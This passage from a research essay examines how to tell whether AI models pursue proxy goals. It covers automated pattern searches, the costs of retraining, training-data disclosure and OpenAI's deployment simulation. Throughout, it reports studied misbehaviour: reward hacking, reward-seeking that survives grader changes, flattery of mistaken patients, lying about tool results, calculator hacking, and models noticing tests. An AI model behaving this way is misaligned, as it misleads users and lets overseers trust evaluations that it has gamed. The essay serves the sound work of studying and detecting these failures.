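| Patterns proposed | 625 | 1,695 |
| Left after merging similar descriptions | 395 | 506 |
| Left after checking the code | 301 | 418 |
| Distinct patterns tested | 172 | 223 |
| Best patterns kept | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed by editing, BERT | 9 | 10 |
| Confirmed by editing, RoBERTa | 6 | 10 |

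The final stage matters because a pattern can predict the label without influencing the model. In film reviews, the search found words that strongly predicted the verdict, but removing them had no significant effect on BERT in any of the 13 cases with enough examples to test. In the sentence pairs, three patterns that influenced BERT did not influence RoBERTa.

But the ten patterns for sentence pairs are fewer than ten different proxies, because three of them measure how many words the two sentences share. When several patterns occur in one text, the edits remove them together, so the effect measured for one may partly come from the others. The test may also have missed a real effect of the one pattern that failed on both models. Removing that pattern lowered the predicted probability by 7.4 points on average, more than for two patterns that passed on BERT, but the pattern occurred in only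 1% of the relevant examples.

*RewardExplainer* applies a similar filter to reward models. It starts from 50 pairs of answers and keeps a proposed explanation only if the reward model disagreed with the human choice and editing the feature named in the explanation, in both directions, changed the score as predicted. This removes many explanations that merely sound plausible. But the search will miss any bias that the reward model shares with the human raters, because it looks only at cases where they disagree.

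Automated searches need such checks because they produce many false positives. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested existing methods in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour. On average, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. The researchers then used half of each method's queries to find patterns and the other half to test those patterns on new outputs. With a further correction, this lowered the false discovery rate to about their target of 10%.

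Their correction uses e-values instead of p-values. An e-value measures evidence and averages at most 1 when there is no effect, so a large one suggests the result is not due to chance. With K candidates and a target rate α, the researcher accepts the k candidates with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth e-value is at least K/(kα). The method works however the candidates depend on each other, so it suits proxies that overlap in unknown ways.

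The drawback is that she needs stronger evidence. To accept ten of 50 candidates at α = 0.1, she needs e-values of at least 50. Under one of the conversions the paper allows, E = 0.5/√p, this requires p-values of 0.0001 or less, while Benjamini-Hochberg would require only 0.02 or less. Madras and colleagues use a somewhat more lenient version, and it still found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries. They recover some of the loss with DISCO, a method that bases the correction on the number of candidates the search actually tested instead of a maximum set in advance. To keep the guarantee, DISCO gives the search only a rough summary of the evidence so far and stops testing a candidate once the evidence is strong enough.

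### A workable procedure

A researcher with dozens of candidates can combine these ideas in four steps.

1. She searches freely on one sample. She can try any prompts, graders and measures she likes, and can have a language model propose candidates, but she treats the results only as suggestions.

2. She writes down a short list of hypotheses before looking at any new data. For each one she specifies the direction of the effect, the prompt, the grader, the measure, the sample size and the correction. Where two candidates are nearly duplicates, she either merges them or plans a test that separates them.

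3. She runs those tests on a second sample. It should contain new prompts, because new answers to the old prompts may repeat the same accidents. The effect sizes she reports should come from this sample, where selection has not inflated them.

4. She reports every test from both stages, including the failures.

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of how AI systems review code, gives an example of the last step. It separates its preregistered confirmatory tests from 42 exploratory ones. It applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to all 42 together and reports each p-value before and after.

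Splitting a fixed amount of data reduces statistical power. An effect of three standard errors in the full sample is only about 2.1 standard errors in each half. If a researcher screens 50 candidates at 0.05 in one half and tests the eight that pass in the other half with a Bonferroni correction, she will detect that effect about 15% of the time. Testing all 50 on the full sample, also with Bonferroni, would raise that to 39%. She should use the full sample if she wrote her list before seeing any data. If the list came from the data, she needs a second sample, because she can't count all the hypotheses that were considered and dropped during the search. New answers from a model are often cheap, though new human ratings cost more.

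### Proxies that nobody listed

No correction can reveal a proxy that is missing from the list, and automated searches can miss proxies too. Ravuru and Srivastava's search can't detect a bias in topic or style that simple code can't capture. When they ran its first stages on preference data about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates was significant. They couldn't tell whether the data had no surface biases or had biases that their code couldn't express.

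Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, partly because their representation of meaning is unlikely to capture correctness. A researcher could most easily compare a proxy with the truth on those questions. In predicting people's choices on the questions they kept, their features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance, but only 30% on Anthropic's data. The rest of the reward model's improvement may come partly from good judgment about the particular prompt and partly from proxies that the method missed.

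Both searches also look for properties of a text, so they could miss a proxy such as continued deployment. A model that pursued deployment would write whatever it expected would lead developers to release it. Its answers might be long for one grader and short for another, so a test of length could come out negative even though the model was pursuing a proxy.

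## Why not retrain the model with the proxy removed?

The tests described so far vary what the model sees. A researcher could instead vary its training. If she suspects that a model writes long answers because its grader favoured length, she can retrain it with a grader that ignores length and see whether the answers get shorter. Langosco and colleagues did the equivalent when they trained new CoinRun agents with the coin moved in 2% of the levels. For a frontier model, the full experiment would cost billions of dollars.

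### What retraining can show

A decorrelation test shows what a model's behaviour follows, but not how training produced that behaviour. Retraining can help explain this because it changes the suspected cause. If the new grader ignores length but is otherwise identical to the old one, and the answers get shorter, the old grader's preference for length was at least part of the cause. Retraining also helps when several candidate proxies overlap. Long answers full of lists could come from a reward for length or a reward for lists, and training one model without the length reward and another without the list reward can separate their effects.

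Retraining doesn't show which fault the original model had. Suppose it aimed at helpful answers and overestimated how much length helps, because long answers kept scoring well. A new model trained without the reward for length would never learn that mistake, so its answers would be shorter, but they would also be shorter if the original model had pursued length for its own sake. Shah and colleagues' game with apples and shields had the same ambiguity, because longer training episodes would have prevented either fault. The developer learns how to prevent the behaviour, which may be all she wants. To diagnose the original model, she still has to give it better information and see whether its errors shrink.

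If the model still gives long answers after it is retrained without the reward for length, that reward may have had no effect on them. Or another proxy, such as a reward for lists, may have been enough to produce them, because answers with many lists tend to be long. To rule that out, a researcher would have to remove proxies in pairs, and ten proxies make 45 pairs.

### Counting the runs

In a modest plan that leaves out the pairs, a researcher trains one baseline version and ten variants, each with one proxy altered. She trains each version three times with different random seeds, for a total of 33 runs. A seed is a number that determines chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values and the order of the data.

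Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million and took 246 million hours of H100 chip time. It warns that the estimate relies on often vague statements by xAI. At that price, 33 runs would cost about $16 billion, roughly four times the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training in 2025. Epoch AI takes the $4.1 billion to cover all of Anthropic's research computing.

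Chips are as big an obstacle as money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI had stopped serving customers and used every chip for this experiment, the 33 runs would have taken more than six months. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days to train, so 33 runs of that length, done one after another on a single cluster, would take between 8 and 15 years.

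These figures are for models from 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which lists its publications up to late November 2026, includes no estimate of training costs for any closed model released in 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, a training run for a successor to Grok 4 one year later would cost $1.7 billion, and the whole plan would cost $57 billion. This is an extrapolation and may be far off for any particular model.

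Most of these proxies come from graders used in post-training, so the researcher might keep the pretrained model and repeat only that stage. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. Its illustrative figures for GPT-4.5 are about $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, which had much more reinforcement learning, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training used 1% to 30% as much computing power as training the base model. The table applies those shares to a $200 million base.

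| What the researcher repeats | Cost of one run | Cost of 33 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of training, at the Grok 4 estimate | $490 million | $16 billion |
| Post-training, at 30% of a $200 million base | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Post-training, at 1% of a $200 million base | $2 million | $66 million |

The costs in the lower rows are probably too low for a 2026 model. In its 2025 article, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, but doubted that such growth could last much more than a year. The same amount of computing also costs more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) explains that chips spend much of reinforcement learning generating answers, which uses a smaller fraction of their peak speed than pretraining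 does.

### Why one run of each version isn't enough

Training each version once would save two thirds of the money, but the researcher couldn't then tell the effect of removing a proxy from the effect of the random seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new pairs of the same kind. But their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

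The 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting values of a small final layer and the random order of the training examples. Yet, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some used the syntax of the sentences, while others did something close to comparing the two sentences' sets of words. Word overlap is a proxy for whether one sentence follows from the other, and in this experiment chance determined whether a model relied on it. The training data fitted both rules, so the test on familiar examples couldn't show which one a model had learned.

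Not all variation between runs is this meaningful. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a different task. The smaller model's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the paper estimates that it would have been only 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Most of the apparent differences came from the particular questions in the test. For the larger model, the measured figure was 2.24 points and the estimate 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real. A researcher therefore needs a large test set as well as several seeds, and can't assume that a bigger model will vary less between runs.

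There is less evidence on pretraining because it costs more to repeat. D'Amour and colleagues provided some of the earlier evidence that slight changes in random factors can alter the result. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studies this more systematically, using ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in training loss.

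Individual answers agreed much less than the averages did. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is how often two models give the same answer and c is how often they would by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On questions with four options, where chance agreement is about 25%, this means two models gave the same answer roughly 62% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably reflects guessing, since models this small get many questions wrong. The result shows that an average can stay steady while many individual answers change, but it doesn't show that different seeds learned different goals.

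Training each version with three random seeds makes some false conclusions less likely. Suppose each run has a 50% chance of producing a model that follows the proxy, whether or not the reward for length is removed. With one baseline and one variant, there is a 25% chance that the baseline follows the proxy and the variant doesn't, which would make removing the reward appear to work. With three runs of each, the chance that all three baselines follow the proxy and none of the variants do is about 1.6%.

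But the plan compares ten variants with the same three baselines. If all three baselines follow the proxy, the chance that at least one of ten useless changes appears to eliminate the behaviour is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or 74%. If the behaviour is a matter of degree, three runs give only a rough estimate of it. Suppose a model's score on the decorrelation test varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard error of 15 × √(2/3), or about 12 points, so she could easily miss an effect of 20 points. To reduce the standard error to 3 points, she would need 50 runs of each of the 11 versions, or 550 runs in all.

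The researcher can use the runs more efficiently by removing several proxies in each one. A Plackett-Burman design, a standard plan for experiments with many factors, needs only 12 runs for ten proxies. She removes each proxy in six runs and leaves it in the other six, in a pattern that keeps the ten changes uncorrelated. Every run then helps estimate every effect, and each estimate has half the variance it would have under the 33-run plan. At the Grok 4 price, the 12 runs cost $5.9 billion instead of $16 billion. This works only if the effects add up. If either length or lists is enough to produce long answers, removing one has no effect unless the other is also gone, and 12 runs can't reliably separate such combinations from the effects of single proxies.

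### Cheaper experiments

Repeating only the post-training, as in the table, does not change what the model learned in pretraining. A pretrained model may already associate length with expertise. If it still writes long answers after post-training with a neutral grader, that association could be the reason. This matters less for proxies that exist only in post-training, such as passing a particular set of unit tests.

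The researcher could save more by branching from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. If she trains three baselines in full and starts the ten variants from each one at the 80% mark, the total is equivalent to 9 full runs instead of 33. Developers can keep and reuse such copies. For example, researchers fine-tuned checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 to study how the model responded to beliefs about graders.

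A branch can only test what the model learns after the branching point. If the proxy was already established by then, the last fifth of training may be too short to undo it, and a negative result would be weak evidence about what caused it. Differences between runs can appear early. In *PolyPythias*, agreement between seeds had fallen to its final level by about step 10,000 of 143,000, or 7% of the way through pretraining. The models kept changing individual answers until the end, so a late branch still has some use, but it inherits a lot from the original run.

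Light fine-tuning takes even less compute. The researcher briefly trains the finished model on examples where the proxy and the intended objective disagree, such as questions where a short answer is better than a long one. If the model quickly learns to write short answers, she knows it is capable of the intended task by the criterion Shah and colleagues use, but she doesn't know why it wrote long answers before. The examples could have corrected a mistaken belief about readers in a model with the right goal, taught a proxy pursuer that the target had changed, or taught either kind of model a narrow exception for similar prompts.

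Researchers outside the companies mostly use smaller models whose weights are public. Some of these, like the Pythia models, also have public pretraining data, so a researcher can alter a correlation in the data and retrain from scratch. Money limits even this work. Çağatan and Zhao trained small models on text gridworlds because they considered retraining frontier models impractical, but their budget ran out and they had to report some of their 14-billion-parameter runs early.

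Small models are a reasonable way to study simple proxies like length, which any language model can follow. They are less useful for studying proxies like a grader's approval or continued deployment, because a model has to know something about graders and releases before it can aim for these. If removing a reward has no effect on a small model that lacks this knowledge, the result is weak evidence about a frontier model that has it.

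### Estimating the effect of removing examples

Data attribution tries to avoid retraining altogether. It estimates how a trained model would have differed if some of its training examples had been missing. One classic approach uses influence functions. Let θ be the model's parameters after training on n examples, ℓ(z, θ) its loss on an example z, and f(θ) the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of a long answer. If training has found a minimum of the average loss, removing z changes the behaviour by approximately

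(1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

The last term describes how z pulls on the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and its inverse converts that pull into the shift in parameters that would result if training converged again without z. The first gradient, ∇f(θ), converts that shift into a change in behaviour. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

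The formula describes a small change to the training data, but removing a proxy usually takes a large one. In the corner maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, agents trained the standard way followed the proxy unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the goal. If only 1% of a dataset's examples did so, a researcher would have to delete 90 of every 100 examples to reach 10% by deletion alone. An estimate based on removing one example at a time isn't reliable for a deletion that large.

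Redundant examples cause a related problem. If 1,000 examples teach a model to write at length and any 100 of them would be enough, deleting one makes almost no difference, so the method correctly estimates a tiny influence for each. Adding up these estimates suggests that deleting all 1,000 would also make little difference. But without any of them, the model would not learn to write at length.

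Reinforcement learning makes the estimate even harder, because the model generates its own training data. If the model had not earned a reward for a long answer early on, it would have written different answers later and earned different rewards for them. A calculation that holds the later answers fixed leaves out this effect. The estimate also applies to only one trained model, so it can't be used to predict what another seed would have produced, and computing it requires access to the training data. It is most useful for choosing which examples to remove in an actual retraining experiment.

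### What developers can afford

The $16 billion figure applies only if a developer repeats its largest run, but developers learn most of what they know about training from smaller runs. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up only 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their accounts when they listed their shares. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

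A large developer could fit a study of proxies into a budget like that. Epoch AI estimates that a company with a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and OpenAI had more than a million by the end of 2025. A large developer could also afford the $2 billion version of the plan, which repeats only post-training. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A developer could save money by adding decorrelation tests to experiments it already runs, since many of them vary the data or the grader for other reasons.

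This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can run controlled experiments on training, but a weaker one to the claim that nobody has diagnosed a given frontier model. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and a proxy that appears only in more capable models won't show up at its scale. Smaller developers also have less money for such experiments. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, less than a third of the estimated cost of Grok 4. Outsiders can't run these experiments on a closed model or check a developer's account of them without access to its checkpoints and data.

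A November 2025 study of reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, by MacDiarmid and colleagues and published by Anthropic, is an example of a developer varying training in this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that training on overt reward hacking can increase misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. It also cites the study on inoculation prompting, a remedy in which developers tell the model in its training prompts that the exploit is acceptable. According to the 2026 paper, this partly prevents the wider misbehaviour because it narrows the gap between what the developers ask for and what the grader rewards.

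Inoculation prompting changes how the training prompt describes cheating, while the grader can reward exactly the same cheating as before. If the resulting models behave differently in other situations, the prompt's description must be the cause. A researcher who records and changes only which actions earn reward may therefore miss part of what determines how a model generalises. Højmark and colleagues add that models trained with inoculation prompts can still generalise in undesirable ways.

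### A proxy that survives every change of grader

Retraining works when the proxy is length, because a model that pursues length scores worse once the grader stops rewarding length. Højmark and colleagues argue that retraining may fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards will score well under any grader, so training cannot penalise it.

For example, answer A is long and has a quality of 6, and answer B is short and has a quality of 7. The old grader adds 2 points to long answers, and the new one scores only quality.

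| What the model pursues | Choice and score, old grader | Choice and score, new grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | A, 8 points | A, 6 points |
| Quality | B, 7 points | B, 7 points |
| The grader's score | A, 8 points | B, 7 points |

Under the new grader, the model that pursues length scores lower, as the researcher hoped. But the model that pursues the grader's score now makes the same choice as the one that pursues quality. If the original model pursued the score and the retrained one does too, she would see the long answers disappear and wrongly conclude that length had been the proxy, when it was the grader's score, which the new model still pursues. The old grader gave the model that pursues quality a lower score than the one that pursues the score, so a flawed grader can push training towards reward-seeking.

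This argument shows that training can't penalise a reward-seeker that always predicts its grader correctly, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Under the new grader, aiming for quality and aiming for the grader's score earn the same reward, so the outcome could depend on the random seed or on which aim is easier to learn. A real reward-seeker will also sometimes mispredict its grader and lose points. Training can act on those losses, but it will probably teach the model to predict the grader better. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeker can be wrong about its graders and that further training typically reduces such errors.

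More varied training could remove simpler proxies but leave reward-seeking in place. The retrained model would behave well wherever it expected a good grader, including in the researcher's tests. To find out whether the model is a reward-seeker, the researcher would have to change what it believes the grader rewards while keeping the intended objective the same.

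## What counts as a distribution shift when the data are undisclosed?

A researcher who can't retrain a model can still test it under a distribution shift, on inputs unlike those it saw in training. Langosco and colleagues could create such a shift by moving the coin because they had built every training level. Outsiders don't know which answers a frontier model's graders rewarded or what people now ask it, so they often can't tell whether a test falls outside the model's training.

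### Flattery on medical questions

Suppose a user tells a model that his chest pain is probably stress, and the model agrees. When another user describes the same symptoms without suggesting a cause, the model tells her to see a doctor. The model can evidently give the right advice but drops it to agree with the first user. A researcher might conclude that the model learned to please people in training and carried the habit into medicine, but whether that is correct depends on what happened in training.

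| What happened in training | What the flattery is | What the developer should change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical questions from mistaken users never came up | Misgeneralization from other subjects | Add such questions |
| They came up, and raters preferred the flattering answers | Plain learning | The raters or their instructions |
| Raters never saw them, but the reward model gave flattering answers high scores | Misgeneralization by the reward model, and plain learning by the language model | The reward model |
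| They came up, and the graders penalised flattery | A habit that training failed to remove | The amount of such training, or its weight |

A flattering medical answer is evidence about how the model generalises only if training didn't reward flattery on medical questions. Similarly, the moved coin was informative only because training had never rewarded an agent for running past a coin.

Even a full record of the training wouldn't show whether the model pursues a proxy or pursues the right goal badly, because the same training could produce either, as with the GPT-4o update. But the record would show the developer what to fix, and it would keep researchers from mistaking behaviour the model was trained to produce for generalisation.

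A record of the training data would have to be detailed to show whether raters rewarded medical flattery. Suppose raters compared 200,000 pairs of answers, and 2% of the pairs were about medicine. If the user offered a theory in a tenth of those and was wrong in a quarter of these cases, 100 pairs remain. In perhaps half of them, one answer agreed with the user and the other corrected him, so the evidence comes down to 50 pairs. Disclosing only that the training data included medical questions would not show whether raters chose the flattering answer in 40 of those 50 pairs or in 10.

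The researcher also needs to know how people use the model. Let U(k) be the share of messages of kind k in real use, and b(k) the rate at which the model flatters in reply to them. The overall rate in use is Σ U(k) b(k). Suppose the model flatters in reply to 40% of messages from mistaken patients and 1% of all others. A test with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 20.5%. If only one real message in 1,000 comes from a mistaken patient, the rate in use is about 1.04%. The test correctly shows that the model often flatters mistaken patients, but the overall rate it gives is nearly 20 times too high.

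The training and deployment distributions can overlap. If a developer trains on its users' conversations, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for GPT-4o, a question new to one version of the model may be in the training data for the next.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Some of the fall may reflect stricter scoring, because 55 indicators were new and the researchers had tightened several others. The table shows the share of indicators each of six companies met in the areas most relevant here.

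| Company and model | How it acquired training data | What the data contained | How people use the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 60% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 20% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 25% |

IBM's score suggests that secrecy is largely a choice, although IBM has less to lose from openness than a frontier company does. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data and companies may see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage. The models in the table date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not reflect what these companies disclose about newer models.

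Even a high score might not resolve the question about medical flattery. One indicator covers a company's instructions to the people who produce its training data, and another covers the objective of each training stage, but no indicator directly covers which answers the graders rewarded. The most useful indicators here are whether a third party has access to the data and whether the company describes the data well enough for someone else to reproduce them.

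No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports. This also affects decorrelation tests, which use questions that separate a proxy from the goal. If a researcher publishes those questions, companies may train later models on them, and a good result might only mean that the questions were in the model's training data.

The companies also publish little about usage, and none gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Wan and colleagues single out Anthropic for publishing findings from one million consumer conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks people do with Claude. Studies like these sort conversations into anonymised categories. A researcher could use them to estimate how many people ask about health, but she would also need to know how many of them state a mistaken theory first.

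### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so in principle it includes the stage where a model would learn to flatter.

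The template requires little detail about that stage. A company ticks a box to say whether it trained on users' conversations with its models. If it used AI feedback, it names the models that gave it, or describes them if they aren't on the market. It describes human-labelled data in a short narrative. It doesn't have to disclose the mix of sources, and it gives the amount of text only as under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. A company could truthfully report that it paid people to rate answers on many subjects, including health, and a researcher still wouldn't know which answers the raters preferred.

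The European Commission says it left out such details to protect trade secrets, including exactly how companies curate data and train models. It designed the summary mainly for people with legal rights to enforce, such as copyright holders, although it also mentions scientific research. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older ones. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

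California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including fine-tuning data. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points and whether synthetic data was used, but developers don't have to disclose which answers earned a reward in training.

The Allen Institute for AI disclosed far more about Olmo 3, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters. In November 2025 it published the pretraining and post-training data, the training code and many intermediate checkpoints. A researcher could search the preference data for conversations with mistaken patients, count how often the flattering answer was preferred, and retrain the model without those pairs. But Olmo 3 is much less capable than a frontier model, and she can't learn from its training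 data how OpenAI or Google trained their models, or how people use Olmo 3.

### Replaying old conversations

A developer does have records of its own models' training and use. In June 2026 OpenAI described deployment simulation, a way to use its traffic to predict how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the details.

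Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and AI graders check it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine mostly concern honesty, such as lying about the results of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model to see whether the forecast was right.

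The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026, all from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, OpenAI's API and the coding tool Codex. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about programming agents, whose users care most about reward hacking on unit tests. OpenAI may also have trained on some of the conversations in the study, in which case replaying them would involve no shift from training.

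### How good were the forecasts?

In the headline result, deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of harmful content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where that rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 13.

The difference is less impressive than it first appears. Three of the older test's six misses were for extremist content. It found no such failures in any model, so it predicted no change. Without extremism, simulation would be right 9 times out of 10 and the older test 7. A developer also can't tell before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, simulation was right 20 times and the older test 16.

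The researchers also forecast exact rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of GPT-5.4's rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, in use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
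| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning says is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation did very well at forecasting how often the model would lie about tools, a rate that more than tripled. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall when the rate rose. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do this as often as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

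The researchers had preregistered a prediction that simulation would beat this simple assumption across all 20 categories. To compare the two, they scored each forecast p by

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of bad replies among N. A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. Simulation had the lower score in 11 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the prediction found no support. Its large gain on lying about tools and its large loss on statements the model's reasoning called false almost cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

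A second preregistered prediction, that simulation would beat the older test on harmful content, did better. Simulation had the lower score in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues decline to call this confirmatory because they corrected an error in the older test's estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction favored the older test, raising the p-value from 0.006. They had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes.

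### New prompts or an unrealistic simulation?

A forecast can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / actual = (forecast from old prompts / forecast from new prompts) × (forecast from new prompts / actual).

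The first ratio isolates the effect of the change in prompts, and the second that of the simulated environment. If the simulation had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the simulation must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the sampling pipeline differed from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. A harder problem is that the results of tools such as web search change from day to day.

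The figure of 2.5 is a rare direct measurement of how much a distribution shift matters for a frontier model. It covers the move from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, two closely related models that people presumably used for similar things. The researchers warn that forecasts might be less accurate if a model gained major new abilities. Usage also changes while a model is in service. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during those weeks.

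Agents that use many tools are harder to simulate, because it would be dangerous to let an unreleased model act on live systems. The researchers had another model generate the tools' responses in replays of coding sessions by OpenAI employees, drawn from a set of about 120,000. A judge, GPT-5.4, was shown a real session and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A better judge might still find differences.

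### Can the model tell that it is a simulation?

Simulation has a clear advantage over most tests because real conversations give a model few clues that it is being tested. The researchers had GPT-5.2 respond to several kinds of prompt. A separate copy of the model then judged whether each transcript came from a test, and monitors read the original model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test.

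| Source of the prompts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions being tested for alignment | Reasoning about oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The similar rates for real and simulated conversations are encouraging, but they don't prove that a model can't tell the two apart. The judge relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, and simulated conversations contain no more of those than real ones. A model trained to spot subtler signs, such as a slightly wrong search result, might do better.

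Developers could use the same method for a decorrelation test. They could search their traffic for conversations with real patients who have mistaken theories, then replay each conversation with and without the theory. The prompts would be realistic, and most would give the model no reason to suspect a test. Such conversations may be rare, as are many of the failures that worry developers most. OpenAI estimates that its simulations can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

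### Why a rate doesn't identify the fault

Deployment simulation estimates how often a model misbehaves, but it doesn't explain why. Calculator hacking, for example, could arise because a grader rewarded web searches and the model learned to run them whether or not they helped. The model might instead be trying to give a trustworthy answer but overestimating how much a search adds to it. A forecast of 35 cases in 100,000 would be equally accurate under either explanation.

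The method can still catch a problem early. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated audit found it when they later simulated that model's release. A developer who had run the audit before release could have checked the training records to see whether a grader had been rewarding searches, which would have been a much better start on a diagnosis than the rate alone.

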